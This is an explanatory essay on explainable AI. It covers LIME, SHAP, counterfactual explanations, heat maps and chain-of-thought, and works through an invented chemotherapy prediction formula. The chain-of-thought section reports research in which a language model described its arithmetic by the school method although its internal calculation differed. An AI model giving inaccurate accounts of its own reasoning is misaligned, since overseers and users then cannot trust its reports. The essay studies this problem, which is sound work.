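# Explainable AI and the objection that transparency gives decision-makers the wrong information

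## Opaque models and the people who use their outputs

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who build, use or are affected by those systems. Many of its standard cases come from medicine. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, describe a patient, Alice, who has advanced cancer and perhaps months to live. She wants to live until her granddaughter is born, in about six months. Her doctor, Bob, enters her details into a decision-support program, which recommends palliative care. Bob himself favours chemotherapy, and he cannot tell Alice why the program's output differs. But he knows of studies in which the program's recommendations led, on average, to better outcomes than physicians' unaided judgment, so he recommends palliative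 care. Alice and Bob are invented, but IBM's Watson for Oncology was a real tool of this kind, which sorted cancer treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

According to *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare*, a patient and practitioner choosing a treatment together need to know how and why the tool reached its recommendation. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that explaining how the tool works provides the wrong sort of information, because Alice needs to understand whether palliative care fits what she cares about, and why.

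### Why people cannot follow some models

Bob's program is a model trained on past cases, not a set of rules its makers wrote for choosing treatments. The makers collected the cases, labelled each with the answer medical experts considered correct, and ran a training procedure that adjusted the numbers inside the model until its outputs matched those answers as often as possible. In Alice's case, the experts counted a treatment as correct if it gave the most quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), a measure that weights each year of life by the quality of health in that year.

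Knowing this target doesn't tell Bob how the model chooses a treatment. As Muralidharan and colleagues point out, the finished model need not estimate the QALYs for every treatment and pick the highest. Validation on new cases can show only that some function of diagnosis, symptoms and history usually picks the treatment with the most QALYs, not what that function is.

How hard it is to find out depends on the function's form. A linear model computes a weighted sum,

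score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a fact about the case and each w a weight fixed in training. Anyone who sees the weight for late payments can work out what one more late payment does to the score. A neural network sends the same facts through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's results, bends them with a simple non-linear function and passes them on. The effect of one input then depends on the values of the others, and a single weight rarely has a meaning that a reader could look up. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, put the number of weights in such networks at sometimes millions. Modern language models have hundreds of billions.

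A model can be opaque for reasons other than complexity. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three kinds of opacity in systems such as credit scoring, fraud detection and insurance. The first is secrecy, when companies or states deliberately hide how a system works. The second is that many people lack the technical training to read a statistical model, even when they have access to it. The third comes from the way machine-learning models work and the scale at which they operate, and it remains even for a trained engineer with full access. A regulator can order a company to disclose its model, and an expert adviser can help a lay person read one, but neither helps much with a network of millions of weights, because nobody can understand the network by reading them.

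One applicant can run into more than one of these at once. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, a close relative of the weighted sum above, and cites interpretability as a motive. That simplicity doesn't help an applicant who never sees the weights. Lenders also have a reason not to disclose them. A borrower can improve the debt ratio that goes into the score by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before, which, as Lipton notes, doesn't change the borrower's ability to repay.

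A black box is a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because someone keeps it secret. Muralidharan and colleagues use a stricter definition, on which even an ideal reasoner could not infer the output from the input. This seems too strong for most neural networks, because anyone who has the weights can calculate any output, and a reasoner with unlimited patience could do it by hand. But people lack a description of the calculation that is short enough to understand. The choice of definition matters little to the dispute, since Bob and Alice are no better off under the weaker one.

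### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

Algorithmic transparency is the openness of a model's workings to human scrutiny. Designers have two main ways to provide it.

Developers can build an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to read directly, such as a short decision tree or a points score. Under Lipton's strict test, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. A decision tree with thousands of branches fails this test, as does a linear model with thousands of inputs, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow than either. Readable weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

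The alternative is to keep the black box and add a post hoc explanation, which uses a second method to explain the output afterwards. Widely used methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input contributed to a given output. Amann and colleagues expect these explanations to be generally less accurate than reading a model that is interpretable from the start, because they only approximate what the black box computes.

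Developers accept that drawback because they often believe a black-box model performs better. Amann and colleagues agree that it does for many uses, but they also report the opposing view of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her co-authors, who attribute the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability to poor modelling.

Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Lipton found in 2016 that "interpretability" had no agreed technical meaning. He used "algorithmic transparency" more narrowly, to mean an understanding of the training procedure, such as a proof that it will converge on a unique solution. In 2020, Amann and colleagues observed that writers still often used explainability, interpretability and transparency as synonyms.

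### Different people, different questions

Calling a model "understandable" doesn't specify who is supposed to understand it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a machine-learning system by role. The two roles that matter most here are the decision-maker, who decides with the system's help, and the decision subject, whom the decision is about. When someone applies for a loan, the applicant is the decision subject. The paper identifies the decision-makers as the senior staff who set the lending policy, because the employee at the counter only passes on the result.

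Tomsett and colleagues found medicine harder and report disagreeing about it among themselves. The doctor chooses which treatment options to offer and is accountable for them to the professional authorities, but the patient, or a parent or guardian, makes the final decision. A patient who shares in the choice is therefore both decision subject and decision-maker. They add that the best treatment for a terminally ill patient depends on how that patient weighs longer life against quality of life. Muralidharan and colleagues later made a similar complaint on Alice's behalf.

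People want to know different things about a model depending on their task. Developers, for example, want to find faults. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that separated high-risk from other patients very well on the hospital's own X-rays but did badly elsewhere. Its outputs depended on traces of the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for its high-risk intensive-care patients. A method that shows which parts of the input drive the output can expose such an error before the tool reaches a clinical trial.

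An auditor reviews many cases together, after the decisions have been made. A financial regulator investigating a lender checks past outputs to see, for example, whether applicants from one group pay more than applicants from another with the same repayment record. An explanation of one refusal would be of little help in making that comparison.

Amann and colleagues compare a doctor interpreting an AI tool's output for one patient with a doctor reading a laboratory test. Doctors understand the general chemistry of the test but have no explanation of how an individual result came about. With an AI tool, they can sometimes get both a general and an individual explanation. From a list of the features that mattered most for this patient, they may see that the case is unusual and the prediction suspect.

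Patients may want something different. *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* reports interviews with people at increased risk of such a death about using AI in decisions on an implantable defibrillator. The participants regarded the AI's predictions as more objective than a doctor's. They thought that checking the tool's reliability was the doctor's job, not something patients could or should do. They also wanted the doctor to talk through with them whether and how the device would fit into their lives, which has little to do with how the model works internally. The interviews covered a single group of patients, so they cannot show how common these attitudes are.

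Explanation tools have so far served engineers better than end users. Jessica Newman, in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, contrasts the dashboards developers use to explore a model's behaviour with the single fact a borrower might care about, such as which late payment lowered their credit score. She cites a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explainable AI, which included about 30 interviews. Most of the deployments were internal, and engineers used them chiefly as sanity checks on their own models. The organisations found it hard to give explanations to end users, partly because of privacy risks and partly because they were unclear about the explanations' purpose.

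### From printed rules to generated reasons

People have wanted AI systems they can inspect for about as long as AI has existed. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces this wish to a 1958 proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy. The best-known early attempt is MYCIN, a program Stanford University researchers developed in the 1970s to identify bacterial infections and recommend drugs. MYCIN was an expert system whose medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules that its builders had obtained from specialists.

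*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows how a doctor could inspect a program's reasoning. In one consultation the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints its current goal, to determine the category of the organism, and lists what it has already established, such as that the organism is rod-shaped and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test). Then it prints the rule that makes the question relevant: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. A second command, HOW, traces an established fact back to the rule that produced it or to an answer the doctor gave earlier.

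A user could hardly ask for more transparency than this, but a gap became plain when William Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. Under one rule, in effect, a patient under eight should not receive tetracycline, an antibiotic. The reason is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. Clancey pointed out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that this reason was nowhere in the program, so MYCIN could display the rule but not justify it. When researchers asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not do so either. The missing element is close to what critics of transparency now call justifiability, a system's capacity to help people understand why its output is correct, if it is correct.

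Rule-based systems also proved too brittle for complex real problems, and the methods that overtook them had no readable rules. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha attribute the later successes of AI largely to techniques that build their own internal representations from data, above all deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. These techniques performed well but were opaque. The abbreviation XAI dates from 2004, but it became popular only after DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted it and launched a four-year programme in May 2017. In Europe, a new data protection law added to the demand for explainable AI because some scholars interpreted it as granting a right to an explanation.

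DARPA had end users in mind, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a system's many alerts to examine more closely. It funded eleven teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. Some teams altered neural networks so that they would learn features people could recognise, some worked on interpretable models, and others inferred a simpler model from a black box's behaviour. Gunning and Aha wrote that a summary of a system's inner workings had not been a sufficient explanation for users of the old expert systems, so the programme planned experiments in which people would perform the same task with and without explanations.

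Language models have since changed what an explanation looks like, because a user can ask the model for its reasons and get them in plain words, either after the answer or as a chain of reasoning before it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues call these self-explanations in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026). Self-explanations don't fit neatly into the older scheme, in which a second method explains a black box, because the same model produces both the answer and the explanation, and asking for the explanation can change the answer. Developers also use language models to turn the output of older explanation methods into ordinary prose. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) applies language models to clinical tools of the sort Bob uses, to explain technical output to readers without technical training.

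A system of this kind could give Bob a fluent paragraph about Alice's prognosis, the side effects of chemotherapy and the date of the birth. Unlike a ranking of influential inputs, the paragraph would read like a case for palliative care. But those considerations might not have affected the output, and the case might be a poor one. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even when its answer was wrong.

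## What explanation methods tell the user

The main explanation methods are easiest to compare on a tool small enough to write out in full. The following one is invented. It predicts how many months of life a cancer patient would gain from chemotherapy:

f = 10 + 4A − 6B − 2AB

A is 1 if the patient has good kidney function and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if the tumour has spread and 0 otherwise. The tool recommends palliative care when f is below 8 and chemotherapy otherwise.

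| Kidney function | Tumour | f (months) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Has not spread | 10 | Chemotherapy |
| Good | Has not spread | 14 | Chemotherapy |
| Poor | Has spread | 4 | Palliative care |
| Good | Has spread | 6 | Palliative care |

The four kinds of patient are equally common, so the average prediction is 8.5 months. One patient has good kidney function and a tumour that has spread. The tool predicts 6 months for her and recommends palliative care. She and her doctor want to know why.

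In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez distinguishes methods that explain one prediction from methods that explain the whole model, for example by training a small decision tree to imitate it on every input. LIME, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and most heat maps explain one prediction. With a readable model, the user can see both how it reached a given prediction and how it works as a whole.

### Reading the model itself

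If the hospital publishes the formula, the doctor can see how the tool gets from any patient's details to its prediction. For this patient, it starts at 10 months, adds 4 for good kidney function, subtracts 6 because the tumour has spread, and subtracts another 2 because both apply. The last term is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one fact depends on the other. Good kidney function adds 4 months if the tumour has not spread but only 2 if it has.

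The table of all four cases also shows that kidney function changes the predicted months but never the advice, which no single weight could show. A decision tree with one question, whether the tumour has spread, would match the formula's recommendation for every patient.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Rudin (2018) concluded in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that such decisions ever need a black box. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, agree that readable models are worth having but consider them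 hard to build for text and images. They add that some complex models may have no equally accurate simple alternative.

Even with the formula, the doctor cannot tell why good kidney function adds 4 months rather than 1. The number comes from the training data and, like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, has no stated reason.

### LIME: imitating the model near one case

Now suppose the doctor cannot see the formula but can run the tool as often as she likes. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", needs nothing more than that. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

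1. Describe the case by features that a person can understand, such as the presence of a word in a text or of a patch in an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the case with some of those features switched off, and run the black box on each copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
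4. Fit a simple model to the outputs, usually a weighted sum with a fixed maximum number of features, and show its weights to the user.

LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the model being explained. L is g's squared error in imitating f, weighted by closeness π, and Ω penalises complexity. In Ribeiro and colleagues' illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

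The chemotherapy patient has only two features, so there are just four versions of her case to run. If every version counts equally, the best-fitting sum is

10.5 + 3A − 7B.

A chart made from this would show +3 for kidney function and −7 for the spread. For the patient, the sum gives 6.5 months, while the tool predicts 6. They differ because the sum has no interaction term. Its 3 months for kidney function is the average of the 4 months that apply without spread and the 2 that apply with it.

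Closeness weights shrink the error. Suppose a version with one fact changed counts a quarter as much as the patient's own case, and a version with both changed counts a sixteenth. The fit becomes 11.28 + 2.4A − 7.6B, which gives 6.08 months. For a patient with poor kidney function and no spread, the same procedure gives 10.08 + 3.6A − 6.4B. The weight for kidney function therefore depends on whose case LIME is explaining and on how fast the closeness weights fall off, although the tool never changes. Babic and colleagues explain this geometrically, noting that a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere. They imagine two loan applicants, Steve and Stacey, who would receive different weights from the same lender's model.

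So LIME finds the simple model that best imitates the tool on cases like this one. This can be useful to a developer. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it got 94% of new examples right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern in this dataset that would not hold in other texts.

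LIME can also fail to find a good imitation. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a weighted sum may fit badly if the model curves sharply even close to the case. The chosen features can also be the wrong ones. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches will explain the label. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, borrow an example about insects to show that a single weight may not be enough, because how much a feature matters can depend on the size of the change. Someone told that a creature has six legs and four wings takes it for a bee. If they then learn that it actually has three wings, they will assume it is a bee that lost one, but if they learn that it has two, they may decide it is a fly.

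Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that such an approximation works like Newtonian physics, in that experts can use it to make reliable "what if" predictions as long as they know where it stops being accurate. A patient who sees a bar chart of weights usually has no way to know where the approximation fails.

### SHAP: dividing up the difference from the average

SHAP starts with the average prediction, 8.5 months, and accounts for the drop to this patient's 6. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. Babic and colleagues explain the rule with the example of two friends sharing a taxi, a woman and a man, where the woman has the better passenger rating. If she orders the car, it costs 10 dollars, and he adds 10 by joining. If he orders it, it costs 15 dollars, and she adds 5. The total is 20 dollars either way, and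 averaging the two cases makes her share 7.50 and his 12.50.

In SHAP, the facts about the patient take the place of the passengers. The value for fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of facts, and the sum runs over every set S of facts that does not include i. The quantity v(S) is the average prediction when only the facts in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders of the facts in which exactly those in S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average change in the prediction when i becomes known, over all orders.

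For the chemotherapy patient there are two orders. With nothing known, the prediction is 8.5. If the doctor learns about the kidneys first, it rises to 10, the average for patients with good kidney function, and then drops to 6 when she learns that the tumour has spread. The changes are +1.5 and −4. If she learns about the spread first, the prediction drops to 5 and then rises to 6, so the changes are −3.5 and +1. Averaging gives

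- kidney function: (1.5 + 1) / 2 = **+1.25**
- spread: (−4 − 3.5) / 2 = **−3.75**

Together they make −2.5, which is exactly 6 − 8.5.

Lundberg and Lee proved that no other way of assigning each fact a number meets three conditions at once. The numbers must add up to the model's output, a fact missing from the case must get zero, and a fact's number must not fall if the model changes so that the fact contributes at least as much as before. LIME with its usual weights can break the first condition, just as the unweighted sum above gave 6.5 where the tool gave 6. Lundberg and Lee also found the weights that make LIME's fitting procedure a way of calculating SHAP values. This is useful in practice because the SHAP formula covers every subset of the facts. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 facts,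 so most software estimates the values from a sample of subsets or exploits the model's structure.

The uniqueness proof takes v as given, but someone has to choose it. Sarpong and Commey argue that there is no assumption-free method of this kind, and that anyone who reports such values should report the assumptions with them. Part of choosing v is choosing what to compare the patient with. If the software compares this patient with one who has poor kidney function and no spread, the starting point is 10 months instead of 8.5, and the SHAP values become +3 and −7, even though the tool, the patient and the prediction are the same. "Why 6 months and not the average?" and "Why 6 months and not the 10 that this other patient would get?" have different correct answers.

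Software must also fill in facts that are treated as unknown, using values either from all patients or only from patients who share the known facts. The two methods agree in the chemotherapy example because kidney function and spread are unrelated there. In real data, facts tend to be related, so filling in from all patients can create combinations that hardly exist, and the model's outputs for those may be meaningless. Filling in from similar patients avoids this, but it can confuse the facts the model uses with facts that merely tend to accompany them. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers have argued for each option, depending on their purpose.

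A user also has to know which output the values refer to. The +1.25 and −3.75 explain the predicted months. If the software instead explains the recommendation, with chemotherapy counted as 1 and palliative care as 0, the average output is 0.5 and this patient's is 0. Kidney function then gets a value of 0 and the spread gets −0.5, because kidney function never affects the recommendation.

SHAP divides the difference between this output and a reference output among the facts. The resulting values are not forecasts of how the output would change if a fact changed. If this patient's kidneys got worse, her prediction would fall from 6 months to 4, a loss of 2 months rather than the 1.25 that SHAP assigns to her kidneys.

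### Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change that alters the output

A counterfactual explanation describes a nearby case in which the model would have given a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused her because her income was £30,000, and that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. She can use this information without understanding the model.

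For the chemotherapy patient, a search can try three alternatives. With poor kidney function, f would be 4 and the advice would stay the same. Without the spread, f would be 14 and the tool would recommend chemotherapy. With both changes, f would be 10, which also changes the advice, but one change is enough. The explanation is therefore that if the tumour had not spread, the prediction would have been 14 months and the tool would have recommended chemotherapy.

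Models with many inputs need a systematic search. Wachter and colleagues look for an altered case x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the real case, y′ is the output the person wants, and d measures the distance between the two cases. The procedure raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. For d they suggest adding up the changes in all the variables, each divided by how much that variable typically differs between people. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few variables, which makes them easier to communicate.

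The choice of distance measure strongly affects the counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They then asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, plain squared distance gave an impossible grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. Adjusting for the different scales of the two variables gave 2.9 and 34.1. For the Black students in their examples, the search changed the student's race, which showed that the network's prediction depended on it. As they point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the output depends.

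A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest difference in the input that would have changed the output. There can be several good counterfactuals for one decision, and Wachter and colleagues recommend offering a varied set, since the smallest change may involve something the person cannot alter. The single counterfactual in the chemotherapy case has this problem, because the patient cannot undo the spread of her tumour. Whether anyone can act on a counterfactual depends on the case; a loan applicant, for example, may be able to raise her income.

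A counterfactual describes what the decider believes rather than what would happen in the world, and Wachter and colleagues say explicitly that this belief need not be true. The claim that the tool would have predicted 14 months is correct even if patients without spread gain only 3.

### Heat maps on images

Suppose that nobody types in whether the tumour has spread, and a neural network works it out from a scan. A list of features is no use here, because the inputs are pixels. Software usually colours the scan to show which areas mattered, but it can define "mattered" in several ways, and the pictures look much alike to a doctor. Sarpong and Commey's survey gives the definitions:

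- A **saliency map** shows the slope of the network's score with respect to each pixel. It answers the question "Which pixels would change the score most if they changed very slightly?" An important pixel can get almost no colour if the score has already levelled off.
- An **occlusion map** comes from covering one patch of the image after another and recording how far the score falls. It answers the question "How much lower would the score be without this patch?" The result depends on what covers the patch, since a grey square in the middle of a scan is unlike anything in the training data.
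- **Grad-CAM** works on a late layer of the network, where each unit responds to some visual pattern. It weights the patterns by how strongly they raise the score for the chosen answer, adds them up, keeps the positive part and stretches the result over the image. It answers the question "Roughly where are the patterns that count towards this answer?"

LIME can produce a heat map as well, by switching patches of similar pixels on and off.

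If a saliency map highlights the liver, the doctor learns that the network's score depended on that area, but not which property of the area mattered. A lesion, a surgical clip and an imaging artefact in the same place could produce the same bright patch. *Feature salience* (2026) found that such maps largely follow the visual structure of an image, whatever the model has learned about the target, which is another reason for caution.

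### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, calculates 13 with Pythagoras' theorem and adds the three sides to get 30. For the chemotherapy patient, a model might write that the spread brings the expected gain down to 6 months, that this is less than 8, and that good kidney function does not make up the difference.

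The steps a language model writes can contribute to its answer. The model produces text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so if it has written that one side is 13, it can use that number when it adds up the sides. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) mentions a proposal to treat the chain of thought as an "externalized computational state", which would make it more like scratch paper than a message to the reader.

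A model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it reached that answer, though readers tend to take it that way. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers looked inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with memorised patterns, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model gave the school method of adding column by column and carrying the one. That method does produce 95, and anyone can check it, but it was not an accurate description of the model's own calculation.

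A reader can therefore reliably check whether the written steps support the conclusion. Finding out whether those steps produced the conclusion requires separate tests on the model, which researchers often skip. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers that work with chains of thought, and estimated that 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, relied on the text as a true account of the model's reasoning. They recommend that people keep using written reasoning to communicate with models and monitor them, but test it before calling it an explanation.

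### When the user has a different question

People who receive an explanation often want to know something it does not contain. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. One applicant, Alex, had received a score of 31. The participants looked at one explanation at a time and tried to answer four questions about it.

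| Question about Alex | Can SHAP values answer it? | Can a counterfactual answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which factors had the biggest impact on the score? | Yes | No |
| Did the current value of this factor help or hurt? | Yes | No |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | No | No |
| What could Alex change to reach a score of 50? | No | Yes |

The participants mostly read the explanations correctly when the answer was there, but when it was missing, they rarely noticed and inferred one from their own assumptions. Four of the nine thought the sign and size of a SHAP value showed what would happen if the factor changed. One reasoned that three factors had counted against Alex, so they must be too low and he should raise them. Seven assumed that whatever appeared in the counterfactual was most important for the original score. The chemotherapy patient, reasoning the same way, would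 conclude from her counterfactual that only the spread mattered, although her kidney function adds 2 months to the prediction.

More explanations did not reliably help. When Xuan and colleagues showed the participants all the charts together, several picked a favourite and used the others to confirm what they already thought. Nine people are too few to show how common such mistakes are, but the mistakes recurred in a follow-up with 316 people, which included questions whose correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had only a SHAP chart with a short note answered 49% of the questions correctly. People who had first practised with a chatbot answered 76% correctly without its help. During practice, the chatbot had pointed out when a question went beyond the chart and then supplied an explanation that did answer it.

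### What the three outputs leave out

That chatbot could help because another explanation of the model contained the answer, but no explanation of the model can answer some of the chemotherapy patient's questions. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, separates the justification for using a model from accounts of its mechanism or of a single output. Mittelstadt and colleagues likewise warn that an explanation of one decision is not evidence that the whole model is acceptable. The linear fit, the SHAP values and the counterfactual each correctly answer a different question about the tool, but all three leave out the following.

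An explanation can match the model perfectly and still not show whether the prediction is true. Suppose the tool learned from patients who took an older drug, and this patient would really gain 9 months. The fit would still be 10.5 + 3A − 7B, the SHAP values would still be +1.25 and −3.75, and the counterfactual would still be about the spread, because all three are computed from f alone. To check the prediction, the doctor would need to know how long similar patients have lived with and without the treatment.

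The explanations don't show whether 8 months is the right threshold. If the hospital lowered it to 5, the advice for this patient would switch to chemotherapy, but the fit and the SHAP values for the predicted months would stay the same. The counterfactual would change, because the smallest change that reverses the advice would now be poor kidney function, which lowers f to 4. The counterfactual depends on the threshold but doesn't show why it should be 8 months rather than 5.

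The formula has no term for what the patient wants. One patient may accept almost any treatment to live six more months, while another with the same kidney function and the same spread would rather spend her remaining time at home without side effects. The tool gives the same prediction and advice for both, and all three methods give the same explanation.

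## Whether the explanations are true of the model

The LIME and SHAP values in the chemotherapy example are easy to check because the tool's formula is known, but a doctor who uses a real black box has no such formula. The older and better-known criticism of explainable AI is that its explanations misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed.

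### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin wrote that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation agreed with the model on every input, it would be a simple model that did the same job, and the developer wouldn't need the black box. So an explanation of a black box that is still in use must differ from it on some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

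This holds for explanations that imitate the model, such as LIME's weighted sum or a small decision tree, but not for counterfactuals, which can be entirely true of a model while leaving out almost everything else about it.

Rudin also pointed out that an imitation can match a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model reached them. The one-question tree for the chemotherapy tool does this, because it ignores kidney function. Her real example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race mattered in it even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and race is correlated with both age and criminal history, so the linear model may have attributed to race part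 of an effect that is due to age. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through these correlations. She suggested calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

With images, an explanation can be accurate and still tell the user too little. In one of Rudin's examples, the heat map of evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map for a transverse flute. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) used the term "interpretability gap" for the uncertainty about which feature in a highlighted area the model used. They warned that people tend to assume it was the feature they would have used themselves.

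### Ersatz understanding and idealised models

Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen (2021) extended the criticism to the user's state of mind in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*. They argued that a post hoc explanation leaves people with the false impression that they understand the black box better, and called the result "ersatz understanding". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, restated the objection as an argument with three premises:

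1. The explanation does not compute the same function as the black box.
2. The explanation does not match the black box's outputs perfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably does not give a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because scientists learn a great deal from models with both faults. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats gas molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and never attract each other. No such molecules exist, yet the law predicts pressure well under known conditions, and a student who learns it understands gases better.

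On this view, LIME's weighted sum is an idealisation of the same sort. It is simple enough to understand, it sets the influence of unimportant features to zero, and it concentrates on small changes to the case, the kind a loan applicant is most likely to be able to make. Fleisher mentions a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. LIME showed that it relied on the snow in the background. A developer who learns this learns something true and important about the classifier, even though the classifier does not compute a weighted sum.

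I think the reply succeeds against the claim that post hoc explanations can never give understanding.

This argument gives less support to any particular explanation. Physicists trust the gas law because they have measured real gases and know where the law fails, and Fleisher agrees that explanations of AI must meet the same standard of evidence. He concedes that many may not meet it yet, since different methods often disagree and some are open to attack.

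### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One data scientist recalled that bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

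The team then applied six methods, including LIME and SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network that classified news articles, they compared the eleven most important words in each pair of explanations. For most pairs, fewer than one in ten of these words appeared in the same position in both. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches of the image similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two methods that rank single pixels showed almost no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001. When the team showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of the responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

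Disagreement between two explanations does not prove that either is false. In the chemotherapy example, LIME gave kidney function a weight of 2.4 and SHAP gave it 1.25, and both were correct answers to different questions. Sarpong and Commey make this point in reply to Krishna and colleagues. They advise users to report a real disagreement only if one remains after checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same comparison and have small estimation errors.

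*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to interactions and correlations between features, and reduces it by dividing the cases into regions where these matter less. In the chemotherapy example, one could separate patients by whether the tumour has spread. Good kidney function then adds exactly 4 months in one group and 2 in the other, so no interaction remains within either group to cause disagreement. A single method can also give conflicting explanations. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which examines flood detection from radar images, reports that explanations made by covering parts of an image change with the settings used to cover them.

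These remedies help a specialist, but a patient or loan applicant who receives one chart won't know that another method would have produced a different one.

### What the impossibility results prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on methods that have two properties, both of which SHAP has. First, the values assigned to the features must add up to the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction. Second, if the model adds up separate effects, one for each feature, each feature must get the value it would get if its effect were the whole model.

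A model with one input shows the difficulty. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone, and one applicant scores 50. The SHAP value for income is then 50 minus the average score.

| Model | Effect of slightly higher income | Average score | SHAP value for income |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Raises the score | 40 | +10 |
| Second | Lowers the score | 40 | +10 |
| Third | Raises the score | 60 | −10 |

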